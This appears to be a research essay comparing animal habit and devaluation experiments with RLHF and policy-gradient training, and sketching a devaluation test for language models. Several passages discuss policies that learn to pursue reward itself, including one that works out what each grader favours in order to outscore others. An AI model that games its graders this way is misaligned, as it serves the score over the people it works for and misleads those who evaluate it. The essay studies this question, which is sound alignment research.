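Some psychologists doubt that reward belongs in the definition of habit. Collingwood (2025) explains in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* that, in experiments, a habit is a link between situation and response that forms when an animal regularly repeats an action in the same context, regardless of the outcome. Until recently, computational models defined habits differently, and many used model-free learning, which stores a running average of the reward each action has earned. Such a system does not respond to devaluation until it experiences the new outcome, but it still depends on reward to learn.

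Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a model in 2019 in which habits store no values. Each time the animal acts, the habit strength of that action moves towards one and the strengths of the alternatives move towards zero:

new strength = old strength + α · (1 if performed, 0 if not − old strength)

Reward affects the habit only indirectly, because a separate goal-directed system makes the animal repeat rewarding actions. A third component gives the habit more influence when actions have little effect on outcomes. Perez and Dickinson accept that the model can reproduce the difference between ratio and interval training, but object that it needs arbitrary assumptions to do so.

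Policy-gradient training doesn't strengthen a response merely because it is repeated. If a response's reward equals the baseline, its advantage is zero, and repeating it has no strengthening effect. The supervised stage before RLHF is a closer counterpart to habit formation, because it makes each example answer more probable without any reward. Training on random reward can also favour responses that are already likely, but through clipping rather than repetition. A weak link between behaviour and reward in RLHF would therefore leave habits from the supervised stage largely in place, without adding the repetition-based kind that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig describe.

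### What a trained policy pursues

The way a policy learned does not determine how it behaves afterwards. A model-free update can produce a network that infers from the prompt what the reader wants and chooses a response accordingly, if responses chosen that way earned more reward. Such a policy could pass a devaluation test without further training, because the new goal is part of its input.

Rats can also learn a goal that depends on context. In a 1991 experiment by Colwill and Rescorla, which Perez and Dickinson describe, one response produced food A and another produced food B during one signal, and the pairing was reversed during a second signal. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats made each response less often during the signal under which it had produced that food. Perez and Dickinson acknowledge that their model can't represent this relation between signal, response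 and food. A language model takes the whole prompt as input, so it can represent such relations easily.

Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives a policy a tendency to repeat whatever earned reward, a goal of producing the intended outcome, or a goal of obtaining reward itself. All three can produce the same answers during training, but two kinds of devaluation would distinguish them. In the table, a policy that has learned to write long answers is told that one fact has changed while the other stays the same.

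| What the policy has learned | Readers no longer want long answers | The grader no longer rewards long answers |
|---|---|---|
| To repeat what earned reward | Still long | Still long |
| To satisfy readers | Shorter | Still long |
| To obtain reward | Still long | Shorter |

A policy trained with ordinary RLHF may merely repeat rewarded behaviour, because it never observes its reward. The score only scales the update, so the network doesn't need to represent it. OpenAI's goblins fit this description, since they became more common even where the reward for them did not apply. But they also spread to new contexts, which makes them a poor match for an animal habit. Perez and Dickinson cite a finding that overtrained rats pressed less when moved to another familiar place.

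A policy might learn to pursue reward because training selects for high scores. If many tasks have different graders, a policy that works out what each grader favours can outscore one with a fixed style, and pretraining supplies plenty of text about graders and tests. But training can reinforce this strategy only if the policy already tries it sometimes. A policy is more likely to pursue the intended outcome when the reward matches that outcome across varied prompts, including prompts where readers want opposite things. These arguments don't establish which tendency dominates in a particular model, and one model could act partly from habit, partly to get reward and partly to achieve the intended outcome.

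If a reward model scores long answers higher even when the user asks for a short one, training rewards the policy for ignoring the request. The policy then learns to fail the devaluation test, even though the link between length and reward is strong. If the reward model instead scores short answers higher when the user wants them, training rewards the policy for adjusting length to the request, and random noise only weakens that effect. Consistent error that ignores the prompt is therefore a more plausible source of habit-like behaviour than a weak link between behaviour and reward.

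### A devaluation test for a language model

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how language models trained under strong and weak contingency respond to devaluation. Schulz's experiments with yoked copies come closest, but they measured how fast the copies learned a new task.

A test could start with two copies of the same model that repeatedly choose between "left", which produces silver tokens, and "right", which produces copper ones. For the first copy, left earns reward 90% of the time and right 10%, so ΔP is 0.8. For the second, left earns reward 60% of the time and right 40%, so ΔP is 0.2. The experimenter then freezes both copies, states in the prompt that silver is now worthless and copper is wanted, and records how much less often each copy chooses left.

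The prompt must not mention left or right, because a request to stop choosing left would be an instruction about the behaviour, which rats in lever-pressing experiments don't receive. The policy also has to know which action produces silver. It might not learn this from reward alone, because training code usually excludes text that the policy didn't write from the update. The prompt would therefore have to show the results of some earlier choices.

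Freezing the model gives this test an advantage over the animal version. Rats tested without food can learn that pressing no longer produces it, which also reduces pressing. A frozen policy learns nothing lasting from the test, and the experimenter can start every trial from the same prompt.

The two copies should choose left equally often before devaluation, or the comparison could go wrong as it did in the table of long answers. The second copy would need roughly four times as many updates, because its expected reward gap is a quarter as large. But more training might affect habit, so another pair should receive equal numbers of updates, with the results compared in log-odds. The test should also be run on the untrained reference model, to show how strongly the statement about silver affects choices without any reward training. Hu and colleagues checked that their rats still avoided the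 devalued food when the levers delivered it again. The equivalent here is to offer the model a direct choice between silver and copper.

If weak contingency produces habits, the second copy should keep choosing left more often than the first after silver loses its value. If policy-gradient training only adds a preference in proportion to the reward gap, copies that start with equal rates of choosing left should respond alike.

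Stating in the prompt that silver tokens are worthless may be too easy a test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* raises a similar concern about people, since telling them that an outcome has lost its value may itself encourage goal-directed thinking and override a habit. The problem could be worse for language models, which are trained extensively to follow instructions. A test closer to taste aversion would be to fine-tune both copies on separate texts in which silver tokens are worthless and the two actions are never mentioned, and then give them the original prompt unchanged.
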